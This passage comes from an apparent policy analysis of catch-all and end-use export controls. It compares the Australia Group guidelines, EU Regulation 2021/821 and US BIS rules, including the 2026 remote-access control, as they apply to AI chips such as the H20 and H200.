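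The group left out some of what made the European version enforceable. The European regulation required each EU country to set a penalty for exporters that fail to notify, whereas the guidelines only state that enforcement and sanctions are important. The regulation also listed the activities it covered, from development and production to storage and dissemination, while the guidelines leave "chemical or biological weapons activities" undefined. Finally, the regulation allowed EU countries to demand a report from any exporter with grounds for suspicion, which the guidelines do not mention.

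### The other supplier groups and Resolution 1540

The other groups adopted similar provisions within two years. Anthony and Bauer, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, report that the Missile Technology Control Regime amended its guidelines in 2003 to give all its members a legal basis for controlling unlisted items. The Nuclear Suppliers Group added a catch-all in 2004.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, the group most relevant to AI chips, adopted a narrower catch-all than the Australia Group. Its members considered a catch-all and a system of consultation on denials in December 2002, according to a statement reproduced by Acronym. A year later they agreed on a version covering unlisted dual-use items that may be intended for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Its two triggers match the Australia Group's. An exporter needs authorization if its government informs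 it of such a use, and must notify the government if it is aware of one itself.

The United Nations Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004. It binds every UN member, including those that had no say in any supplier group. Brockmann calls it the first international legal requirement to have adequate export controls. The resolution requires states to control exports of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, their means of delivery and "related materials", and to establish "end-user controls".

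This is weaker than a catch-all. The resolution, which the Australia Group reprints in its booklet, defines related materials as those covered by relevant treaties or arrangements or included on national control lists. An unlisted steel vessel would normally fall outside that definition. The resolution doesn't explain what end-user controls are, and it has no rule for exporters that know of a weapons use or are told of one by their government. A state could argue that it complies by checking the buyers of listed goods. The resolution separately requires states to outlaw assistance to terrorists and other non-state actors that seek these weapons, so a person who knowingly sold such a group an unlisted vessel should be committing a crime. But such a law applies after the sale and doesn't give officials a license application to examine beforehand.

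### The no-undercut rule

The 2002 guidelines also contain a "no-undercut" rule, meant to stop a buyer who is refused by one member from getting the same goods through another. If one member has denied a license, another may license an essentially identical export only after consulting the first, but it does not need the first member's consent. For equipment, "essentially identical" means the same or similar specifications and performance, and the same consignee (the party that receives the goods). The rule lapses when the denial expires or the issuing government withdraws it.

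The Australia Group's guidelines expressly exclude catch-all denials from the no-undercut rule, which requires a member to consult the country that refused a sale before approving a similar one. For example, if Japan refuses to license a 50-liter fermenter for a company, Switzerland must consult Japan before approving the sale of a similar one to that company. But if the fermenter holds 19 liters and Japan refused it under its catch-all, Switzerland can approve the sale without consulting anyone. Brugger described the rule at the time without this exception, which was still in the 2015 version of the guidelines.

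Members are only "encouraged" to exchange information on catch-all denials. So Switzerland might not know that Japan had refused, and the dealer in Switzerland would have no reason for suspicion and nothing to report. The guidelines give no reason for the exception. The reason may be that a catch-all denial often rests on intelligence about one buyer. The government may not want to share that intelligence, and other members may not want their trade to depend on evidence they haven't seen. Difficulty comparing unlisted goods can't be the reason, because a definition based on specifications works for a 19-liter fermenter as well as for a 50-liter one.

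Even if governments shared every denial, they would miss some cases. If a government tells an exporter that an order may be for a weapons program, the exporter will often drop the order without applying for a license. There is then no denial to share, and the buyer can try another country.

### What the provision leaves to each member

The guidelines are not legally binding, so their effectiveness depends on members' commitment and national laws, as the Australia Group acknowledges. The group has the most leverage when a country wants to join, because applicants must first adopt the guidelines and build a working licensing system. It can rarely use that leverage, since only Mexico and India have joined since 2007.

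The guidelines also leave the judgment of risk to each government. They list factors for officials to consider, such as whether the stated end use is appropriate and whether the buyer has diverted goods before. By 2015 the Australia Group had added the role of brokers and other intermediaries, and the quality of export controls in the countries along the way. But the list is open-ended and gives the factors no weights, and the decision remains the government's "sole and sovereign judgment". Two members could therefore follow the guidelines and still reach opposite decisions about the same buyer from the same information.

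The catch-all has no common standard of evidence either. The guidelines do not specify how strong the grounds must be before a government informs an exporter that an item "may be" intended for weapons, and they do not define "aware". In the United States, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, but another member could require actual knowledge. The same email from a customer would then oblige an American dealer to act and leave a foreign competitor free to ship. The guidelines also do not set a deadline for the government's decision after an exporter reports an order, or state whether the exporter must hold the goods in the meantime.

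It is hard to tell how much this matters in practice, because the group keeps its exchanges about denials confidential and outsiders cannot count how often members use their catch-alls or how often they disagree. Brockmann does report that many states prefer outreach and catch-alls for emerging technologies, whose technical parameters are changing too fast for a good list entry.

### What would carry over to AI chips

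Using a catch-all as a stopgap until officials agree on a parameter fits AI chips well. BIS did not require a license for the H20 for 17 months, while it had no threshold that covered the chip. Under a rule like the Australia Group's, a government could have required licenses for particular sales as soon as it had grounds for concern about the buyer. As under the Australia Group's rule, a server dealer concerned about a customer would report what it knew, and officials with access to intelligence would decide whether the sale needed a license.

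The guidelines also have a rule on components that could be useful for controlling AI chips. Members should not let exporters defeat the controls by putting a listed component inside an unlisted product, if the component is the product's principal element and the buyer can feasibly remove it or use it for other purposes. To judge whether a component is the principal element, officials weigh its quantity, its value and the technical know-how involved. A server full of listed chips would clearly meet this test. High-bandwidth memory packaged with a processor might not, depending on how easily a buyer could remove and reuse the memory.

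The no-undercut rule would be easy to apply to listed chips, because TPP and memory bandwidth give officials an exact way to judge whether two products perform similarly. For unlisted chips, governments would have to drop the exception for catch-all denials, or a buyer refused in one country could order the same chips in another.

The prohibited end use is much harder to carry over to AI chips. Treaties that nearly every country had joined already banned chemical and biological weapons, so a government that required a license was helping to enforce a ban that the buyer's own government had usually accepted. No treaty prohibits training an AI model, and doing so is lawful almost everywhere. If a catch-all replaced "chemical or biological weapons activities" with "AI training", it would cover banks, hospitals and universities. Governments would first have to agree on which training they object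 to, and excluded states would have more reason to call the result discriminatory.

The catch-all provision already covers AI chips in one narrow case. The H200 is not on the Australia Group's lists, but an exporter would still need authorization to ship H200s if a member government informed it that they may be intended for a laboratory that designs nerve agents. It is less clear that the provision would apply if the laboratory rented the same chips from a foreign data center. The guidelines deal with transfers of equipment, materials, technology and software, and a customer who rents computing power may receive none of these.

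A catch-all control on AI chips would also affect much more trade. The Australia Group can claim that its controls have a minimal effect on total trade because they affect sales to only a few countries interested in chemical or biological weapons. Officials can often test a buyer's story, for instance by asking why a paint factory needs a glass-lined reactor. But a data center operator can give a plausible commercial reason for buying almost any number of chips, and can change what runs on them the day after an inspection.

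The Australia Group's members are unusually like-minded, and Brockmann points out that it is the only one of the four supplier groups without Russia. Even so, it needed more than a decade to agree on a catch-all that most of its members already had. Wassenaar would be the natural place for a common rule on AI chips, but it also decides by consensus, and Russia is a member.

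## The catch-all clauses of the EU dual-use regulation

The European wording on which the Australia Group's catch-all was based is still law, in a longer form, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), the current successor to the 1994 regulation. It binds companies in all 27 member states directly, but each state's licensing office decides who needs a license and who gets one. The European Commission, the EU's executive, maintains the common list and publishes information about national measures.

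Article 3 requires a license to export any item on the common list, Annex I, from the EU, whatever the destination. Four more articles deal with items not in Annex I. Article 4 is the general catch-all, Article 5 covers surveillance technology, and Articles 9 and 10 let member states keep national lists and use each other's.

### Article 4: weapons, embargoed countries and illegal arms exports

Article 4 applies when somebody intends an unlisted item for one of these uses:

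- Chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can deliver them. The destination doesn't matter, and the text covers almost every stage from development to storage.
- A military end use, if the buyer's country or the destination is under an arms embargo.
- Parts for military goods that left a member state without a license or in breach of one, such as a replacement chip for a smuggled drone.

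The rule on embargoed countries is narrower than it sounds, because the regulation counts only these activities as a military end use:

- building the item into goods on a member state's military list
- using production, test or analytical equipment, or its components, to develop, make or maintain such goods
- using unfinished products in a factory that makes such goods

The definition of military end use depends on how an item is used, not on who buys it. It covers servers that a private firm builds into a tank, but not identical servers that an army buys for its payroll.

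The definition of an arms embargo matters even more for AI chips. The embargo must come from a decision or common position of the Council of the EU (the member states' ministers), a decision of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or a binding resolution of the UN Security Council. The EU's embargo on China comes instead from a political declaration that the European Council, the heads of state and government, made in June 1989 after the killings around Tiananmen Square. On a literal reading, Article 4 therefore covers an unlisted chip for a Chinese nuclear warhead but not one for a Chinese tank.

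### Informed, aware or suspicious

The exporter's duty depends on what it knows and who told it:

| Trigger | What the item's use must be | What follows | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authority informs the exporter | The item is or may be intended for an Article 4 use | The exporter needs a license | All 27 states |
| The exporter is aware | The item is intended for such a use | The exporter must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a license | All 27 states |
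| The exporter has grounds for suspecting | The item is or may be intended for such a use | The exporter needs a license | 16 states |

The first two rows match the Australia Group's rules. The suspicion standard comes from Article 4(3), which is optional for each member state. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026) lists sixteen states that have adopted it: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Romania, Slovenia and Sweden. The other eleven, including Germany, France, the Netherlands, Spain and Poland, have not.

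The count of 16 includes Belgium, although only Flanders and Wallonia have adopted the standard there. Bulgaria counts itself among the 16, but the provision it cites requires a license where the conditions of the EU articles are met and doesn't mention suspicion.

Suspicion also has a heavier consequence than awareness. An Austrian dealer that suspects a weapons use needs a license, while a German dealer that is aware of one has to report it and wait for a decision. A German dealer that only suspects such a use has no duty under Article 4. The regulation doesn't define "aware", so German officials and courts decide how much evidence a dealer can ignore before it counts as aware.

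National choices on brokers, who arrange sales between two countries outside the EU, make the pattern stranger. Spain has adopted the suspicion standard for brokers but not for exporters. A Spanish broker therefore has to notify the authorities if it suspects that an unlisted chip on its way from Taiwan is meant for an Article 4 use, but an exporter with the same suspicion about a chip in Spain does not.

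An exporter that needs a license applies in the member state where it is established and supplies details of the end user, destination and end use. The authority usually also asks for a signed end-use statement. Officials must consider international commitments, sanctions, foreign and security policy, and the risk of diversion. The regulation has no American-style license review policy, so the applicant knows which factors officials will consider but not whether they favor approval or denial. National law or practice sets the time limit for a decision.

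### Article 5: surveillance technology

Article 5 applies the same structure to items that a buyer may use for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter needs a license if the authority informs it of such a use, and must notify the authority if it is aware of one "according to its due diligence findings". That phrase implies that the exporter has screened its customer. Only ten states have added a suspicion standard for these items.

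Article 5 covers only unlisted items specially designed for the covert surveillance of people through information and telecommunication systems. An AI chip is a general-purpose product, so the article does not cover it, even if the buyer is a secret police force. The article could, however, cover a complete interception system containing the same chip.

Unlike Article 4, Article 5 also has a procedure for turning individual warnings into a public rule. When one state requires a license, the others have 30 working days to review its information. If all 27 agree that essentially identical transactions should need a license, the Commission publishes the items and, where appropriate, the destinations in the EU's Official Journal. The states must then review the notice at least once a year and consider proposing the items to the supplier groups.

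### Articles 9 and 10: national lists and borrowed ones

Under Article 9, a member state may ban the export of unlisted items or require a license for it, for reasons of public security or human rights. It must notify the Commission and the other member states, giving precise reasons, and the Commission publishes the measure. If the state adopts a list, the exporter only has to compare its product with the entries, as with Annex I, regardless of what it knows about the customer.

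Nineteen states report measures under Article 9, but three of them (Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and Denmark) cite only a power to restrict exports by government order, not a working list. Some entries on Germany's list apply to particular countries. Germany requires a license for fermenters of 10 liters or more if the buyer or destination is in Iran or North Korea. That requirement covers the 19-liter fermenter, which falls below the Australia Group's threshold.

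Article 10 lets one member state require a license for an item on another's national control list. If Finland lists an item and Germany doesn't, the German authority can still require a license by informing a German exporter that the item may be intended for a use of concern to public security or human rights. An exporter that already knows of such a use has no duty under Article 10 until the authority contacts it. The article doesn't define "use of concern", so the authority has much more discretion than under Article 4, which covers specific weapons uses.

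### How member states notify and consult one another

When an authority requires a license under Article 4, it must tell its customs service immediately and send the other member states and the Commission the relevant details, especially the item and the end user. It may withhold these details if it considers the transaction or the information too sensitive. If it then refuses the license, it must notify all these parties. A refusal stays valid until the state revokes it. The state reviews each refusal every three years and must explain its reasoning at the third review.

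Before another member state decides on an application, it must check whether any member state has refused an essentially identical transaction, meaning one with essentially the same technical characteristics and the same end user or consignee. If so, it must consult the state that refused, which has ten working days to confirm that the transactions match. If that state doesn't reply, they are treated as not matching. The state handling the application can still approve the export, but must inform the other member states and explain why.

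Article 4(6) applies this procedure to unlisted items, which the Australia Group's no-undercut rule does not cover. If Austria refuses a license for a 19-liter fermenter and the buyer's next supplier applies in Germany, the German authority must consult the Austrian one. The weakness is that consultation begins only when a supplier applies for a license, and a German dealer that has not been warned about the sale and does not know of any problem with it will not apply. Germany would have to connect Austria's notification with the dealer's order in time to warn the dealer, or its customs officers would have to notice the shipment.

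A member state can veto an export license that another member state is considering only if the goods are located in its own territory. It has ten working days to object. This veto doesn't apply to most exports to a short list of friendly countries. A state that believes an export would harm its essential security interests can also ask another state to refuse or revoke a license, but the consultations that follow are not binding.

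The regulation provides for an annual public report on the controls, though the Commission may leave out licensing data whose release would harm national security or help suppliers outside the EU undercut a refusal. Even complete totals of catch-all decisions and denials would be a poor measure of how much trade the clauses stop, because they exclude orders that exporters dropped after a warning.

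### Which AI chips the EU lists

Until November 2025, Annex I had no threshold for AI chips like the American one. The Commission can normally add items only to match commitments that member states have accepted in the supplier groups or by treaty. For chips, the relevant group is Wassenaar, where any participant can block a decision. According to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), the Commission referred in January 2024 to reports that Russia was blocking decisions on emerging technologies. It proposed that member states confirm among themselves that they had accepted the commitments, so that the Commission could then list the items.

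On 23 May 2025, all the member states accepted the commitments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) records that they did so "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", which connects the new entries to the Commission's legal power even though Wassenaar itself had not agreed to them. The new entries are numbered in the 500s to set them apart.

Entry 3A501.a.16 took effect on 15 November 2025, two years after the comparable American thresholds. It covers chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more, calculated with the American formula. The EU's explanatory note appears to contain a mistake. It gives 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits as two ways of reaching 6,000. The first is correct, but 300 × 16 is 4,800, the American threshold. The drafters seem to have adapted the American note and updated only half of the example.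 An A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so an exporter that relied on the example would have applied for a license it didn't need.

The next update fixed that gap for data-center chips. It took effect on 20 November 2026, a day after the American rule on remote access. According to National Law Review, it adds chips with a TPP from 1,600 to below 6,000 if their performance density is at least 5.92 and they are designed for data centers. The following table applies both versions to chips discussed earlier:

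| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Listed from 15 November 2025? | Listed from 20 November 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| A100, A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| RTX 4090 | about 5,300 | about 8.7 | No | No |
| H20 | 2,368 | about 2.9 | No | No |

The RTX 4090 is not on the EU list because it is a gaming card. The H20 is not on it because the EU has no equivalent of the American bands for less dense chips, though the H20 would fall outside those bands too. The two lists now match for most data-center chips, but a chip with a TPP of 5,000 and a density of 5 would need a license under the American entry and not under the European one.

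National lists could fill such gaps. Lester (2026), in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, reports that Finland's list covers high-performance chips such as GPUs and TPUs (the main types of AI accelerator) and related computers and technology, but gives no performance values. She describes the Dutch list as focused on chipmaking equipment, which Spain's list also includes. The electronics and computer entries on Germany's list cover chips for extremely low temperatures, quantum computers and chipmaking, and have no threshold for AI accelerators.

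### One unlisted chip, two buyers

Suppose a dealer in Munich wants to sell 500 H20 chips to a customer in a country that is under an EU arms embargo but not under wider sanctions like those on Russia, which separately ban many chip exports. The example leaves aside American law, which might also apply because the H20 is an American design.

The first customer is a military laboratory. Under Article 4 the result depends on the laboratory's project:

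- If it will build the chips into guidance computers for listed weapons, the sale has a military end use.
- If it will run simulations to design an armored vehicle, the sale probably has one, provided that the authority accepts a computing cluster as analytical equipment.
- If it will train a general language model to help its staff write reports, the sale fits none of the definitions.

Using AI chips to train software that directs troops is harder to classify. Article 4 would cover this use if the software is on the military list and the authority treats the chips as equipment for developing it.

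Even in the guidance-computer case, the dealer needs a license only if the German authority informs it of the use, or if the dealer reports what it knows and the authority decides to require one. The customer's name ought to make the dealer suspicious, but suspicion alone does not create a license requirement in Germany. In Austria, the dealer would need a license for the same order as soon as it had grounds to suspect what the chips were for. If the laboratory designs nuclear weapons, Article 4 applies in both countries whether or not there is an embargo.

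The second customer is a commercial cloud company that will rent the chips to local businesses. Article 4 does not cover this sale by default, and Article 5 does not cover the chip. If the German authority learns that an arms manufacturer will use some of the computing power to design weapons, it can inform the dealer under Article 4, which applies even if the items only "may be" intended "in part" for such a use. If the threshold on Finland's list is low enough to include the H20, the authority can instead use Article 10 and cite public security. If it does neither, the dealer can ship without a license.

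If the arms manufacturer becomes a customer of the cloud company a year later, the export is already complete, and Article 4, unlike the American rule, does not require permission for a new use of installed chips. A license could have included conditions on later customers, but the dealer never needed one.

The regulation is less clear about chips that never leave Munich. If the dealer rents them to the laboratory over the internet, it exports no goods. Sending software or technology abroad electronically also counts as an export, but the laboratory mostly receives the results of its own calculations. Article 8 covers technical assistance, which Article 2 defines to include "any other technical service", so an authority might argue that renting out computing power qualifies. For an unlisted chip, that argument would be available only in states that have extended Article 8 to unlisted items.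 Only seven report having done so, and Germany is not one of them.

### Public triggers and 27 authorities

The best argument for these clauses is that anyone can read them. Before a company takes an order, both it and its customer abroad can find out which uses matter, and that the company needs a license if its authority warns it of such a use but must report the use if it becomes aware of it on its own. The definition of military end use leaves out many things that armies do with computers, but lawyers can base arguments on its wording. Sharing refusals for unlisted goods also addresses a weakness that the Australia Group deliberately left open.

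The triggers are public, but an Article 4 warning goes to one exporter, and others may never hear of it. The main objection to the catch-all clauses is that 27 authorities can apply the same words differently. They can disagree about what a dealer knew, whether a cluster is analytical equipment, and whether a refusal elsewhere was justified. Goods also move freely within the EU, so a dealer in Vienna could send chips to a partner in Munich and export them from there. Under Article 11, Austria may require a license for that transfer if the dealer knows the final destination is outside the EU, but it does not have to.

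Notification reduces these differences but does not remove them. It works best when one member state has refused a license and the buyer's next supplier applies for one in another member state. It does little for the first sale, or when the second supplier has no reason to apply. The European Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* is part of an overall evaluation of the regulation, which member states could use to consider a common suspicion standard.

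For AI chips, the differences between authorities probably matter less than the short list of uses in Article 4. Most large buyers are commercial data centers, whose ordinary business is not on that list. If all 27 states adopted the suspicion standard, the dealers in Munich and Vienna would have the same duty when selling to the military laboratory, but both could still sell H20s to the cloud company without a license.

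## US end-use controls that depend on what the exporter knows

A German dealer that becomes aware of a forbidden use has to report it and wait for a decision, whereas an American dealer immediately needs a license. Under US law, a dealer can also be treated as knowing something that it only has good reason to believe. BIS has used this knowledge standard in a series of controls on AI chips since October 2022. Under the latest, which took effect on 19 November 2026, BIS expects a seller to find out who will rent the chips from its customer.

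### What counts as knowledge

Under the EAR, knowledge of a circumstance includes awareness of a high probability that it exists or will occur, and the regulations treat "reason to know" and "reason to believe" as variants of the same term. They don't define "high probability" as a percentage, so a seller with mixed evidence can't be sure whether it has knowledge under the rules.

Red flags are often the best evidence of what a seller knew, though in an ordinary sale a red flag doesn't create a license requirement by itself. Suppose a buyer in Penang orders more servers than its building can power. If the buyer shows the seller a lease on a larger site, the seller may ship. If the buyer has no explanation, the seller should drop the order or take the matter to BIS. A seller that ships anyway will find it hard to claim that it didn't know.

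BIS can also give companies the relevant knowledge by publishing it. General Prohibition 10 forbids companies to sell, finance, store, use or service an item if they know that somebody has broken the export rules in connection with it. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) describes how BIS applied this rule to aircraft after Russia invaded Ukraine. BIS published a list of planes that had apparently flown to Russia or Belarus without a license, and from then on any company that serviced a listed plane was aware of a high probability of a violation.

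On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that Huawei's Ascend AI chips were probably made in breach of US rules. Officials later told industry groups that even exporting a part for someone else's server could break those rules if the server contained an Ascend chip. Lichtenbaum, a former assistant secretary of commerce, finds the legal basis for that position unclear.

### Supercomputers in China

The October 2022 rules' control on supercomputers in China took effect on October 21. Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* (2022) describes it as generally covering any item under US jurisdiction that will be used for these supercomputers, whether the seller is American or foreign.

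The regulations define a supercomputer as a system that can reach at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic meters). A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. The space equals 6,400 square feet of floor with racks six and a half feet high.

An H100 performs up to 67 trillion operations per second at 64 bits, so about 1,500 of them reach the limit. The H20 is very slow at 64 bits but reportedly performs 44 trillion operations per second at 32 bits, so about 4,550 of them would also count as a supercomputer. In 2024, a seller that knew its H20s were meant for such a supercomputer needed a license, even though the H20 was below every threshold in entry 3A090.

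The seller often won't know whether its chips will go into a supercomputer. A Chinese internet company that orders 20,000 H20s may put them in one hall or divide them among ten cities, and it can decide after delivery. It could also spread its racks so far apart that no area of the defined size contains enough chips to count as a supercomputer. The 2022 control applied only to supercomputers in China, so it did not cover a Chinese company that used one in Malaysia.

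### Chips "for an entity" headquartered in China

The October 2023 rule introduced a license requirement based on the company rather than the machine. It applies worldwide to chips "for an entity" with headquarters or a parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), the parent test was meant to stop companies from getting chips through their foreign subsidiaries and branches.

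The rule clearly applied when a Shenzhen company's Singapore subsidiary bought its own servers, but it was much less clear whether it applied when a Singaporean data center bought servers and rented them to the Shenzhen company. National Law Review points out that the rule didn't expressly include renting in the phrase "for an entity". Many companies concluded that renting was lawful.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and the guidance of May 2025

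In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule. It extended the license requirement for advanced chips to the whole world and sorted countries into tiers, with easier access for close allies. It also added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. One of the rule's license exceptions allowed a customer to receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license.

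Industry and allied governments protested the Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The announcement left sellers unsure whether the older "for an entity" requirement for the fastest chips still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had moved it into a different part of the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that the requirement survived because it predated the Diffusion Rule. It also told "bona fide" data center operators that, "until further notice", they didn't have to stop using or servicing chips they already had.

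BIS issued two other pieces of guidance on 13 May 2025, alongside its warning about Huawei. One concerned cloud companies that train models for customers headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. It warned that a chip seller might need a license if it knew that a foreign cloud company would use its chips for such training and that the model would serve a military-intelligence purpose or a weapons-of-mass-destruction program. This guidance applied older end-use controls and did not restrict most commercial training.

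The other piece of guidance listed red flags for diversion and checks sellers could run on new customers. According to National Law Review, the guidance directed sellers' attention to data centers above 10 megawatts. This made sense for catching shell companies, since a buyer that orders thousands of chips but has no building with enough power will probably send them elsewhere, but it was less useful against a real data center with a Chinese tenant.

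The November 2026 rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its tiers, its control on model weights and its 26.9 million TPP exception. It kept the worldwide reach of US jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. Most of the other controls would have little effect without that reach.

### The new control on data centers

The control on rented computing power is in section 744.24 of the EAR, and the seller's knowledge triggers it. The limit of 12 million aggregate TPP applies to access that a data center gives, or will give, to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, including foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The control covers the same chips as entry 3A090, except for high-bandwidth memory sold on its own. No license exceptions apply unless BIS provides one.

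*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gives two main reasons for controlling the rental of advanced chips by D:5 companies. These companies already needed a license to buy the chips, so BIS calls the control on renting them a "logical extension". BIS also argues that rented chips can train models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

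National Law Review converts the threshold into hardware:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The new threshold is about 45 percent of the Diffusion Rule's 26.9 million TPP, but it limits how much computing power covered companies can use at one time, regardless of when the data center bought the chips. The Diffusion Rule's figure limited how many chips a customer could receive each year. The new threshold is also far below the scale in the 2025 guidance. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 758 H100s need roughly one megawatt before cooling.

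Because TPP measures speed, the threshold doesn't depend on how long a customer rents the chips. A Chinese company would exceed it by renting 800 H200s for a weekend but not by renting 750 for a year. DeepSeek's V3 training run, which took 2,048 H800s less than two months, would take 750 H200s about five months. The rule would therefore slow a developer like DeepSeek but not stop it from training a model of that size. It would be a much greater obstacle to training the far larger models of 2026.

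The control applies to data centers in any foreign country, including those that American companies run. But National Law Review notes that it doesn't apply to chips in the United States, since nobody has exported them. Under this rule, the Shenzhen company could rent 5,000 H200s in Virginia without anyone needing a license.

### Linked data centers and indirect customers

The rule adds up a customer's access across "linked data centers", which are sites connected so that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. A digital connection is enough, so a data center company can't stay below the threshold by giving a customer 400 H200s in Johor and another 400 at a linked site in Jakarta. This closes the gap in the 2022 definition of a supercomputer, which depended on how close together the machines were.

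The rule is less clear about several customers in one place. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H200s, each has access to about 6.3 million TPP, but together they have 12.7 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) concludes that the rule doesn't clearly resolve whether to add the two amounts together. A cautious operator would add them, and might then turn away the second company.

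BIS also wants to reach Chinese companies that use a middleman. According to the preamble (the explanation that BIS publishes with a rule), access counts as being "for" a covered company if the data center's customer is based elsewhere but trains models for a D:5 company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. The first two cases are straightforward ways to evade the rule, but the third is much broader. For example, a Singaporean startup might rent 1,000 H200s, train its own model and sell subscriptions to an office in Shanghai. Read literally, the preamble would require a license for the startup's data center, even though no Chinese company controlled the chips.

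### When the data center won't answer

The seller usually deals with the data center, not its customers, so it has to rely on the data center's customer checks. These checks must cover whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. National Law Review reports that BIS included control as well as ownership so that companies can't avoid the rule through restructurings and spinoffs.

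If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the rule presumes that the seller knows of the prohibited use unless the seller resolves the problem before shipping. Under the usual definition of knowledge, BIS would have to point to facts that made a Chinese tenant highly probable, but here the missing information is enough, even if the data center has no Chinese customers and is only protecting its customers' privacy.

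The main weakness of a knowledge trigger is that it rewards sellers for learning as little as possible. The presumption addresses this, but it also burdens honest sellers, because "sufficient" has no fixed meaning and a seller can't easily test what a data center operator says. A dishonest operator that fills in every form may look safer than an honest one whose contracts forbid it to name customers.

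Under the de minimis rule, foreign-made products are normally not subject to the EAR if controlled American content makes up a small enough share of their value. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that resellers can't rely on this rule for an American chip in a server assembled abroad if anyone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use.

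### Later changes of use, and the 90-day deadline

The rule can apply to chips that are already installed because BIS treats a switch from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", which already required a license in many cases. The duty applies to whoever possesses the chips, even a company that took no part in the original export.

Foreign operators may never have read the EAR, so the rule requires sellers to send a notice with any unlicensed shipment. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the notice must explain the 12 million TPP limit, the need for permission before a change of use, and the recipient's own duty to know its customers. The seller must keep a record of the notice.

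A data center that was already serving Chinese customers on a large scale has 90 days to get a license if it wants to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and stresses that the operator must have the license by then, not just have applied for it. BIS controls how quickly it decides, so an operator that applies on the first day could still miss the deadline. Operators that miss it "face future export restrictions". The provision applies to a "significant volume" of computing power but doesn't define that term. The 12 million TPP threshold is the obvious candidate.

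The exception for commercial recommender systems applies only if the covered company uses the chips for nothing else. The system must only rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and must not generate new text, images, video or software or incorporate a model that does. A company that ranks videos and also trains a chatbot on the same chips would not qualify, nor would a shop whose recommender writes product descriptions.

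To use the exception, the supplier must report the covered company's name, the aggregate TPP and the checks it has made. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) found an apparent contradiction between the regulation, which exempts recommender systems, and its preamble, which suggests that existing operators serving them may continue for only 90 days before they need a license. The text of a regulation normally prevails over its preamble, but Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

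### Five more countries, and the Emirates

The rule's other main license requirement applies regardless of what the exporter knows. It covers shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and transfers within them, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. When BIS reviews applications, it considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well the country cooperates on enforcement. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

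License review makes up for some of the weakness of the data center control, because BIS may notice a Chinese tenant that a seller in Malaysia missed. For exempt American buyers, BIS gets a monthly report instead of a license application. National Law Review says the report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, any additional end users, the product, its TPP and the quantity. An American cloud company in Johor can therefore receive chips without a license, but it needs one to rent 800 H200s to the Shenzhen company.

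Law firms disagree on whether the rule added a sixth country, the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a new license requirement for the UAE, with an exception for approved companies. BIS's summary of the rule names only the other five, as do most law firms.

The difference probably comes from a rule of July 2026, which put the UAE in the same favorable country group as Japan and South Korea. Hawkins (2026), in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*, reported that this would let the Emirati government and approved companies buy AI chips without a license. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) explains that BIS kept the license requirement for everyone else. The approved buyers are government agencies, eight American companies including Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Emirati firms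 G42 and Core42. Approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026).

The November rule may have restated this requirement when it rewrote the surrounding section, which would explain why Holland & Knight counted it as new. Either way, a seller needed a license to ship H200s to an unapproved Emirati company before November and still needs one now.

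### Whether BIS has the authority

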